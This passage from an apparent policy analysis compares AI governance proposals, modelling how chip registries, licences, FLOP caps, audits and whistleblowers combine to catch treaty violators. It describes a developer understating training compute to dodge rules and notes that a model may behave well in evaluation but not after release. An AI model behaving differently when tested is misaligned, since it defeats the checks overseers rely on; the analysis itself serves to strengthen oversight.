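The state under attack would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Using the draft's last resort against a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty could start a nuclear war, and the threat to use it might not be believable.

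### Where several rules fail together

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the technical, tracking and legal parts of their plan to the legs of a tripod, which may collapse if one is removed. The comparison is accurate, but it also means the plan has no backup if one part fails. Adding rules makes an agreement safer only if one can fail without making the others fail.

Facility declarations, training licences and FLOP caps can easily fail together, because inspectors can enforce them only where they know there are chips. Let k be the chance that inspectors know about a violator's site. Suppose that n separate checks operate at known sites, and that each has a chance c of exposing the violation. Then

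chance of catching the violator = k × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

In an invented example where k is 80 per cent and c is 70 per cent, two checks catch the violator 73 per cent of the time, and a third check raises this to 78 per cent. If inspectors instead kept two checks and improved their search until k was 90 per cent, they would catch the violator 82 per cent of the time. A better search for chips can therefore catch more violators than another licence would.

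Whistleblowers can help because they may know about a site that inspectors have missed. If they had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the violator, adding them to three checks would raise the chance of detection from 78 to 84 per cent. Electricity records and satellites add less than they seem to if the violator plans for both. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can generate its own power, which would keep the site out of a utility's records.

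Secure controls built into new chips could reduce the need to locate them. But owners of older chips could decline to install the necessary firmware, as Scher and colleagues warn, so inspectors would still have to find those chips.

A developer could evade several of Aguirre's rules at once by reporting a false FLOP total. If it reported a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁴, the run would appear exempt from registration and far below the cap, and probably small enough to avoid the strictest liability. An advantage of the capability tiers is that they would still apply, because a regulator could tell from the model's behaviour that the reported figure was implausible.

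The developer plans have a similar weakness, because a safety case, an outside audit and a government's decision on whether to block a release may all rely on the same evaluation. If the model behaves well in the test but not afterwards, the three checks together give little more protection than one. Embedded evaluators offer some independent evidence, since they can see how the company trained the model and whether its staff had doubts. But a company is most likely to end voluntary access when the evaluators have found something serious.

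No proposal in the table has binding rules in all five layers that cover both people and AI systems. The MIRI draft could benefit from the security rules in Amodei's June plan, because thieves can copy a model without moving a chip or starting a training run. Amodei's plan would benefit even more from a chip registry, which could reveal a developer that had never invited an evaluator.
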